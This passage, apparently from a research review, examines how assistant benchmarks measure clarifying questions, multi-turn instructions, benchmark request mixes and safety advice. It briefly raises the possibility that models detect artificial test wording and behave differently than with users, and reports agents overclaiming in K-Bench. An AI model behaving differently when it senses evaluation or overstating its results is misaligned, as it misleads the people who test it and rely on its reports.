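When models were given documents, they asked for clarification nearly two-thirds less often but recognized ambiguity about as often on average, so the gap widened in relative terms. Su and Cardie suggest that a supporting passage acts as a cue that the question is answerable. A retrieved page about the 1982 film, for example, contains an obvious answer to "Who played Annie?" and no reminder of the other versions. Documents also raised accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, so answering straight away succeeded more often. Many tasks made from web text also pair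 a question with a page that answers it. Training on them might strengthen the tendency to answer without asking, but the study didn't test that.

The models in these tests are no newer than GPT-4.1. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its ten models and found a different pattern. The test has 6,120 short conversations with simulated users, and at each turn the model has to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 94.8% of the time when users replied vaguely and it should ask again, but only 36.8% of the time when they replied precisely and it should answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite fault, scoring 36.5% with vague users and 96.6% with precise ones.

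Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as a conversation gets longer. That fits Qwen2.5-7B but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked too many clarifying questions. The exact scores also deserve little weight, because two of the paper's tables conflict. Llama 3.1 8B averages 71.2% when results are split by type of user, but no more than 53.4% on any turn when split by turn. Still, some models clearly ask often when the test gives them that option.

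### Details that arrive in later messages

Users often supply missing information later, whether or not the assistant asks for it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how well models use this later information. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, drawing them from existing tests of coding, database queries, software commands, mathematics, table captions and summaries. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

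In one of the problems, Jay needs 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and doesn't mention the melting until the last message. An assistant that answers just before that message will calculate three hours, but the correct answer is five.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations and found that splitting an instruction across several messages lowered the average score by 39%. Giving the same pieces together as a list lowered it by only about 5%, so most of the drop came from spreading the pieces out rather than rewording them. The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Scores in the best tenth of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models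 tended to offer complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on those answers.

A further test supports this explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the instructions were split across messages and 76.6 when a final message restated them all. It scored 90.9 when it received them in a list at the start. The most likely cause of the remaining difference is the failed attempts still in the conversation. Forgetting can't explain it, because the final message contained every instruction.

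In the 2026 version of their study, Laban and colleagues report that warning models to expect an incomplete request and several turns improved scores by only about 1%. Such a warning doesn't necessarily include instructions for handling the situation, which may be why it helped much less than directly prompting models to ask questions did in Rifts.

Waiting is unusually safe in the simulation because the user always provides the remaining pieces. A real person might give up, or never mention the melting. Laban and colleagues think losses would be larger in real conversations for such reasons. However, few people reveal a request in five tiny pieces, though GPT-4o's results were already much worse with only two.

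Newer models do slightly better. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the six tasks with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split factual questions that require several linked facts across multiple messages. The ten models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 17% lower on average when they answered from memory. When the models could search documents, the drop was 11.7% if the search used all the user's messages so far and 16.3% if it used only the latest. Splitting a question can therefore make the search worse as well as the answer. These smaller losses don't show that the models are better at conversation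 than the ones Laban tested, because the tasks are different and several of the models are small.

*ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents on follow-up requests that depend on the conversation so far. It doesn't split a single instruction into pieces. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the judge didn't see evidence from the agent's earlier work, so the grading may account for part of the drop.

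### When is a question worth asking?

Asking costs the user time, so an assistant should ask only if the expected loss from guessing is greater than the burden of the question. If the user's reply would settle the matter, the rule is to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the loss from having to read and answer a question.

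Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 1982 film and the rest mean one of two other versions. Answering a clarifying question takes the user 15 seconds, and asking again after a wrong answer takes 20. Guessing the 1982 film therefore wastes an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 seconds, so it is better than asking. Naming all three actresses is better still if the longer answer takes only five extra seconds to read.

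Now suppose the user asks for a two-page article about *Annie* for a newsletter, and a wrong guess would waste 10 minutes. The expected loss from guessing is 0.4 × 600 = 240 seconds, far more than the 15 seconds a question takes. Writing about all three versions would no longer be a quick alternative. With these values of p and c, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 37.5 seconds.

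Replies don't always settle the matter. If the user's reply still leaves a 10% chance of error, the question saves (0.4 − 0.1) × 600 = 180 seconds, which is still well worth it. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a general version of the rule for a question q:

Σ P(y | q) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a) > c.

EU(a) is the expected benefit of action a given what the assistant believes now, and EU(a | y) is the expected benefit of that action after the user gives reply y. The sum averages over the possible replies. A question has no value if every likely reply would lead to the same action, even if the assistant is very uncertain about what the user meant.

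It is hard to estimate whether a clarifying question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a model propose five interpretations of the request and five questions. The assistant asks the best question only if its estimated value, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting immediately. The method depends on reasonable estimates of how likely each interpretation is, and models that call half of all clear questions ambiguous may not provide them.

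### People often guess too

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people weigh the same considerations and ask for clarification when their best available action risks a substantial loss. This would explain why they leave so much ambiguity unresolved when a mistake would do little harm.

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a building game. One player, the architect, can see a target structure and describes it to a builder, who places the blocks. Experts marked 16 references to objects or places as ambiguous, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks. The human builders asked about none of them. When language models took the builder's place at the same points, the number of relevant questions they asked ranged from none for Llama 2 without extra prompting to five for Llama 3.3 70B.

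These counts are tiny, and the comparison favours the models, because their prompt required them to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, while the human builders apparently had no such rule. But the study shows that a model can notice an ambiguity that a person misses, and that asking would sometimes have helped. One builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work, whereas a model at the same point asked which of two things the architect meant.

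More often, the builders placed some blocks and then checked with a question like "like that?", which is sensible in a game where removing a block takes a moment. They also asked 182 clarifying questions in the 100 conversations, typically about something the architect had left out, such as "what color blocks?" So they asked about missing details, but hardly ever about ambiguous wording. An assistant that asked about every phrase with two possible meanings would behave quite unlike a person.

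### Missing examples or single-turn scoring?

A shortage of examples is one possible reason that assistants answer so readily. Another is that developers often train and test models by scoring a single response, before the user has replied. A clarifying question scores poorly this way because its benefit comes later. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a question, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than asking. Su and Cardie favour a similar explanation. They argue that training rewards responses that annotators rate as helpful and gives models little reason to reveal uncertainty.

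Single-turn scoring fits the evidence better than a lack of examples does. It would lead models to answer even when they can identify an ambiguity, and to ask more questions when a prompt changes what counts as a good response. It could also explain why models gave more than the user asked for in 45% of turns, since covering several possible needs is a good strategy when only one response is scored. A lack of examples would explain the results better if models couldn't recognise ambiguity or write a suitable question, but they can do both to some extent.

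Recent agents also differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) compared three models over 100 work sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models probably share web text, so differences in the companies' later training are a likelier cause, though that training may also have included different web-derived tasks.

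Further training can change how models handle incomplete requests. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a method that recovers 75% to 100% of the performance lost when instructions arrive in pieces. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) proposes rewarding a model for withholding an answer as well as for answering correctly. Neither approach identifies what caused the problem. Researchers could investigate the cause by training one model on web-derived tasks alone and another on a mix that includes unclear requests, then training copies of each with rewards given either after one response or at the end of the conversation.

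Web-derived data could matter even if scoring is the main cause. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the many instructional articles in pre-training text incline models to follow instructions rather than ask about them, though they didn't test this. Rewarding good questions also works only if the model already asks some. If it asks in one response in a thousand, the reward will rarely apply. A developer who switched to scoring whole conversations might therefore still need to add some examples of good questions first.

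## What do tests built on each distribution measure?

A test needs a set of requests as well as a way to score the responses, and the mix of requests can decide which assistant wins. If w(t) is the share of the test's requests that are of type t, and s(t) is an assistant's average score on that type, the overall score is

S = Σ w(t) × s(t).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistant A scores 90 on factual requests and 60 on personal ones, while assistant B scores 80 and 75.

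| Mix of requests | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% factual, 20% personal | 84 | 79 |
| 40% factual, 60% personal | 72 | 77 |

Both assistants score 78 when 60% of the requests are factual. A developer who tests on mostly factual web-derived tasks will pick A, even if most users would be better off with B.

The weights affect which assistant wins only when each scores higher on one type of task. Even the right weights can't correct a misleading s(t). A test could contain the right share of personal requests but use wording no user would, or take points off a short, kind response for lacking detail.

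### Similar topics and hard requests

MixEval takes its mix of topics from the web. Ni and colleagues replaced each query they had found in Common Crawl with the most similar item from 18 existing benchmarks, which gave them 4,000 questions with known answers. This keeps a query's topic but can change its kind of task and form. None of the benchmarks includes writing a cover letter, so MixEval replaces a query that asks for one with a question that has a set answer. Trivia questions from TriviaQA make up 31% of MixEval, and exam questions from MMLU another 21%.

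Even so, MixEval ranked models much as the voters in Chatbot Arena did. The rank correlation was 0.93, or 0.96 for a harder version of MixEval, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Realistic topics can't fully explain this, because GSM8K, which contains only grade-school math problems, had a correlation of 0.78, while BoolQ, whose questions come from Google searches, had a correlation of only 0.37. A likelier explanation is that the models ranged from very weak to very strong, and the strong ones were better at most things.

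MixEval is less helpful for comparing close rivals. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored 79.7 on it, but their Chatbot Arena ratings in May 2024 implied that people would prefer Haiku's response about 61% of the time. Ni and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between models' scores before and after the training that turns them into assistants. MixEval therefore mostly measures what models learn in pre-training and would reveal little about how later training changes their manner with a distressed user.

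Two other tests take their requests from logs but keep only the harder ones.

| Test | Where the requests come from | Main selection rule | Scoring | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval | Existing benchmarks | Similar to a query on the web | Known answers | 4,000 |
| Arena-Hard | Chatbot Arena | At least six of seven qualities, such as complexity | A model judge compares each response with a standard model's | 500 |
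| WildBench | WildChat | At least one of three models rates the task harder than "easy" | A model judge uses a checklist for each task | 1,024 |

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts, which they grouped into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had. Zhu and colleagues later used the same qualities to select examples for attributed grounding, so the 3am message would not qualify here either. Li and colleagues then took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, so a topic's weight in the test doesn't depend on how often people ask about it.

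The prompts were selected this way because it brought the ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.915 with 250 prompts selected for the seven qualities, but only 0.455 with 250 WildChat prompts drawn at random. Noise explains only part of the difference, because the random prompts still separated 76% of pairs of models with confidence. The random prompts probably put some of those pairs in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena. This may be because the model judge is unreliable on simple or vague requests, or because the models that are best at hard requests aren't the best at ordinary ones. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, but the second possibility matters to anyone choosing an assistant for everyday use.

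*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to its source log, WildChat. It keeps only the last conversation from each device, so that a few heavy users don't dominate, and samples tasks to roughly match WildChat's mix of categories. By the paper's count, over 57% of Arena-Hard is coding and debugging. But WildBench also leaves out queries under 10 tokens, conversations with more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. The three models rated difficulty by the knowledge and reasoning a task requires. The 3am message requires little of either, so they might well rate it easy, although a good response takes tact.

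Selecting hard requests also exaggerates the differences that users would notice between models. Suppose 90% of requests are easy and two models both score 95 on them, while on the other 10% one scores 70 and the other 40. The models differ by 30 points on a test of hard requests but by only 3 points in ordinary use. A developer needs the 30-point figure to judge which model is more capable and the 3-point figure to decide whether to pay more for the better one.

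All three tests are now more useful for their methods than for ranking the latest models. The best models scored about 88% on MixEval in 2024, although Patel and colleagues could still use it for their small models in 2026. WildBench's second version dates from May 2024. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the online collection that holds Arena-Hard, lists its last update as April 2025. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes a second version with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, which should make the test less dominated by code.

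### Common uses without a test

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) looked for common uses of AI that the usual tests leave out. They sorted tasks from a study of Danish workers into six uses, then checked these against Anthropic's data on four million prompts to Claude. They focused on the 100 most common work tasks, which accounted for just over half of the prompts. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses.

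| Use | Share | Test that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None widely adopted |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Creative-writing section of Chatbot Arena |
| Finding information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarising | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None widely adopted |

The gap for reviewing work is probably smaller than the table suggests, because SWE-bench tests whether a model can correct errors in existing software, which Miller and Tang count as both reviewing and technical assistance. The usual tests don't cover feedback on a person's own writing, such as whether an email sounds rude. MRCR fits summarising less closely than it appears to, because it measures whether a model can find particular pieces of information planted in a long artificial text. The table is also based only on work tasks, so the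 analysis can't show how well tests cover personal requests.

A test may also cover less than its name suggests. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 sets of benchmarks for items relevant to a described use. The tool found far fewer relevant items for "programming in Go" than for "programming in Python". A model judge rated 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant for academic subjects such as law, but only 56% for practical uses such as tips for winter gardening. The tool may be worse at finding items for practical uses, but Diddee and colleagues suspect that few exist.

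They also found that the form of a question can change how models rank. Models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could drop almost to the bottom when asked to complete a passage instead. A developer who chose a test by topic alone could therefore get either ranking.

### The same questions with people involved

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, isolated the effect of having people ask the questions. They put 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning directly to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, asking each model every question 50 times. Then they paid people to answer the same questions after chatting with one of the models. Participants could word their messages however they liked and earned an extra 10 cents for each correct answer.

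On their own, the models differed in accuracy by 25 points. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used them, and to 5 when people had first tried the question by themselves. The questions were the same throughout, so a different mix of topics can't explain the change.

Part of the explanation is that people left out essential details. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message did not closely copy the question, and many people asked a related question that lacked essential details.

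People also made up for some of the smaller model's mistakes. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate than the model alone on only 15% and less accurate on 57%. ChatBench measures what a person and a model achieve together, which is closer to what users care about than the model's score alone. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern implicit in MMLU, in which the person copies the question, the model answers and the person accepts the answer.

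However, the participants were answering someone else's questions and had the full wording in front of them. A person with a real problem may understand it better but not know which details matter. The study also can't show what happens with requests for advice or writing, which have no single correct answer.

Hiring people is expensive, so Chang and colleagues tried having GPT-4o play the user. It made too few of the mistakes real users make, and so greatly overestimated people's accuracy. After they trained it on the real conversations covering 60% of the questions, the correlation between its results and people's on the remaining questions rose from about 0.4 to about 0.64.

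A cheaper alternative is to look for complaints in existing logs. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 WildChat conversations. The model marked 63% as failures of some kind, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The 79% is inflated because most of the conversations contain only one user message, so those users sent no later message in which they could complain. In conversations with several turns, the figure was 50%, so a developer who counted only complaints would still miss about half of the failures there.

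Potts and Sudhof also had newer models respond to 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures became much less common, but most were still invisible. That is almost inevitable, since no user was there to react to the new responses.

### Synthetic questions for search-based systems

Researchers can measure how much synthetic questions distort a test of a system that searches documents for answers, because each question has a known source page. Kucia and Gawlik tested three search methods for their university chatbot on 1,851 generated questions and on the 165 student questions that had a known source page. The table shows how often each method returned that page in its first five results.

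| Method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Search by meaning, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Search by meaning and keywords, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Always return the five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |

On the students' questions, a fixed list of five pages did as well as the best search method because so many students wanted the same few pages. The academic calendar alone accounted for a quarter of the questions. The list had an advantage because the researchers already knew which pages the students had asked for. It would also fail every student who needed any other page, and the average score doesn't show this.

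Kucia and Gawlik conclude that generated questions led to the wrong choice of search method. The evidence that the order of the methods reversed is weak, because scores of 0.545 and 0.527 amount to 90 and 87 correct results out of 165. The evidence is better that the keyword search, which took about eight times as long as the fastest method, had no advantage on students' questions. Keywords help with long, detailed questions, but students typed short ones such as "Timetable?"

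Every method did worse on students' questions, and the change in topics doesn't fully explain why. Scores also fell within six of the seven largest categories, so the students' wording must have made the questions harder. The exception was class schedules, where students' short queries easily matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

A test made of real questions can also misrepresent what users ask. The 165 scored questions included every question about the academic calendar but only 47% of those about class schedules. As a result, calendar questions went from 7.5% of all the students' questions to about 15% of those scored.

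van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, are more positive about generated questions, at least for some decisions. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model answers using documents that a search has found.) They used two public datasets and two from the software company Pega, with about 100 human questions and 100 generated ones for each. They then checked whether both kinds of question ranked the same systems in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

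τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

In the first experiment, four systems used the same model but differed in how much text the search returned. On most scoring measures, the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average τ of 0.84 on one and 0.67 on two others. Four systems form only six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means one pair is in the wrong order. In the second experiment, the search stayed the same and the systems used different models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The rankings often disagreed, and some were closer to reversed than to matching.

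Retrieving more text generally helped with both human and generated questions, so a test using either kind would show this benefit. Choosing between models is harder because they have different strengths and writing styles. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and their reference answers, so models that write like GPT-4o may have had an advantage. The human questions in the Pega datasets had a similar problem, because experts produced the reference answers by editing a model's answers, which could favour similar models.

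This also helps reconcile the two studies. Adding keywords to a search helps with some questions and not others, so its measured value depends on the mix of questions in the test. Generated questions are a reasonable way to compare two settings if one is better for nearly every kind of question, but a developer often can't know that without trying some real ones. Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 real questions before release.

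### Real requests in safety tests

Before 2026, researchers tested models' digital security advice with misconceptions and common questions that experts wrote down. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) used people's own requests instead. They found 14,727 security and privacy prompts among 1.7 million from WildChat, sorted them into nine categories, and selected 30 requests for advice from each. Five models answered each of the 270 requests 10 times, and three model judges scored the answers with checklists like WildBench's.

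Real requests included situations that a list of common questions might omit. Some people wanted to know whether a shopping app was safe, and others wanted a reply that would waste a scammer's time. One user told the model it was a security consultant and asked it for 100 ways to attack a web browser, supposedly so the flaws could be fixed. Someone protecting a company or an attacker could send the same request, so a test that includes such requests can check both whether an assistant refuses dangerous requests and whether it still helps people protect themselves. Informal wording also caused mistakes. Llama 4 mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

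GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10, which counts as good, on 98% of the requests, compared with 47% for Llama 4. Repeating each request showed that a model's answers can conflict even when they score well, which an average doesn't show. For example, two of Claude 4.7's answers about whether HTTPS makes a website safe scored 9 or more but gave conflicting accounts of what HTTPS guarantees. Llama 4's answers were the most consistent, despite having the lowest scores.

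Kim and colleagues did not give the same models a set of expert-written questions, so we can't tell how much using real requests changed the scores. They also started by removing conversations flagged as toxic, which probably excluded some of the most dangerous requests. The test is therefore better at measuring how models handle everyday security problems than serious attempts to cause harm.

Artificial wording could also reveal to a model that it is being tested, and the model might then behave differently than it would with users. None of the studies in this section measured that effect. A developer can remove this clue by copying requests from its own service, as K-Dense did for K-Bench, its test for scientific agents. Brueckner and colleagues found that overclaiming was the most common fault, which the judges noted in 31.4% of assessments. The models also scored lower for scientific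 accuracy (6.22 out of 10) than for communication (7.33). K-Dense keeps the requests private, which makes it harder for other developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are typical.

### Frequency and stakes

Security and privacy prompts made up just under 0.9% of the WildChat prompts that Kim and colleagues searched. A random test of 1,000 of those prompts would contain about nine, so an assistant that got every one of them wrong would lose less than one point out of 100. A test that matches traffic is a good guide to how often users get a satisfactory response. It is a poor guide to how much harm the bad responses do, which also depends on the stakes:

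expected loss = Σ p(t) × f(t) × L(t).

Here p(t) is the share of requests of type t, f(t) is the assistant's failure rate on them, and L(t) is the loss from one failure.

Suppose a hypothetical assistant receives 10,000 ordinary requests and 20 from people in danger. A bad response does 1 unit of harm if the request is ordinary and 1,000 units if the person is in danger.

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
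|---|---|---|
| Failures on ordinary requests | 500 | 800 |
| Failures on requests from people in danger | 10 | 2 |
| Share of all requests handled well | 94.9% | 92.0% |
| Total loss | 10,500 | 2,800 |

C scores higher than D on a test that matches traffic, but it does nearly four times as much harm. D is the better choice if failing a person in danger is more than 37.5 times as bad as an ordinary failure.

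People will disagree about how much worse one failure is than another. A developer can avoid settling that question for everyone by collecting a few hundred requests of each important type, however rare, and publishing a separate score for each. Anyone can then combine the scores using their own estimates of how often each type occurs and how bad each failure is. Kim and colleagues took this approach when they sampled equally from nine categories. A random sample would need about 35,000 prompts to include 300 about security and privacy.

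Some serious requests are too rare to appear in a log, or come from people who don't yet use the service. Web-derived tests can cover these requests, because a developer can generate questions about any subject that has a page. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, the generated questions drew on 165 sources and the students' questions on only 53. Procedures for writing a thesis made up 1.2% of the students' questions, or about four of them, while the generated set had well over 100. A wrong answer about a thesis deadline might delay a student's graduation, which is more serious than the missed class that may follow a wrong answer about the timetable. Four questions are too few to show whether the chatbot gets those deadlines right. The generated questions could show whether it can find the right page, but they would have to be worded like a student's to show whether it can do so from a two-word question.
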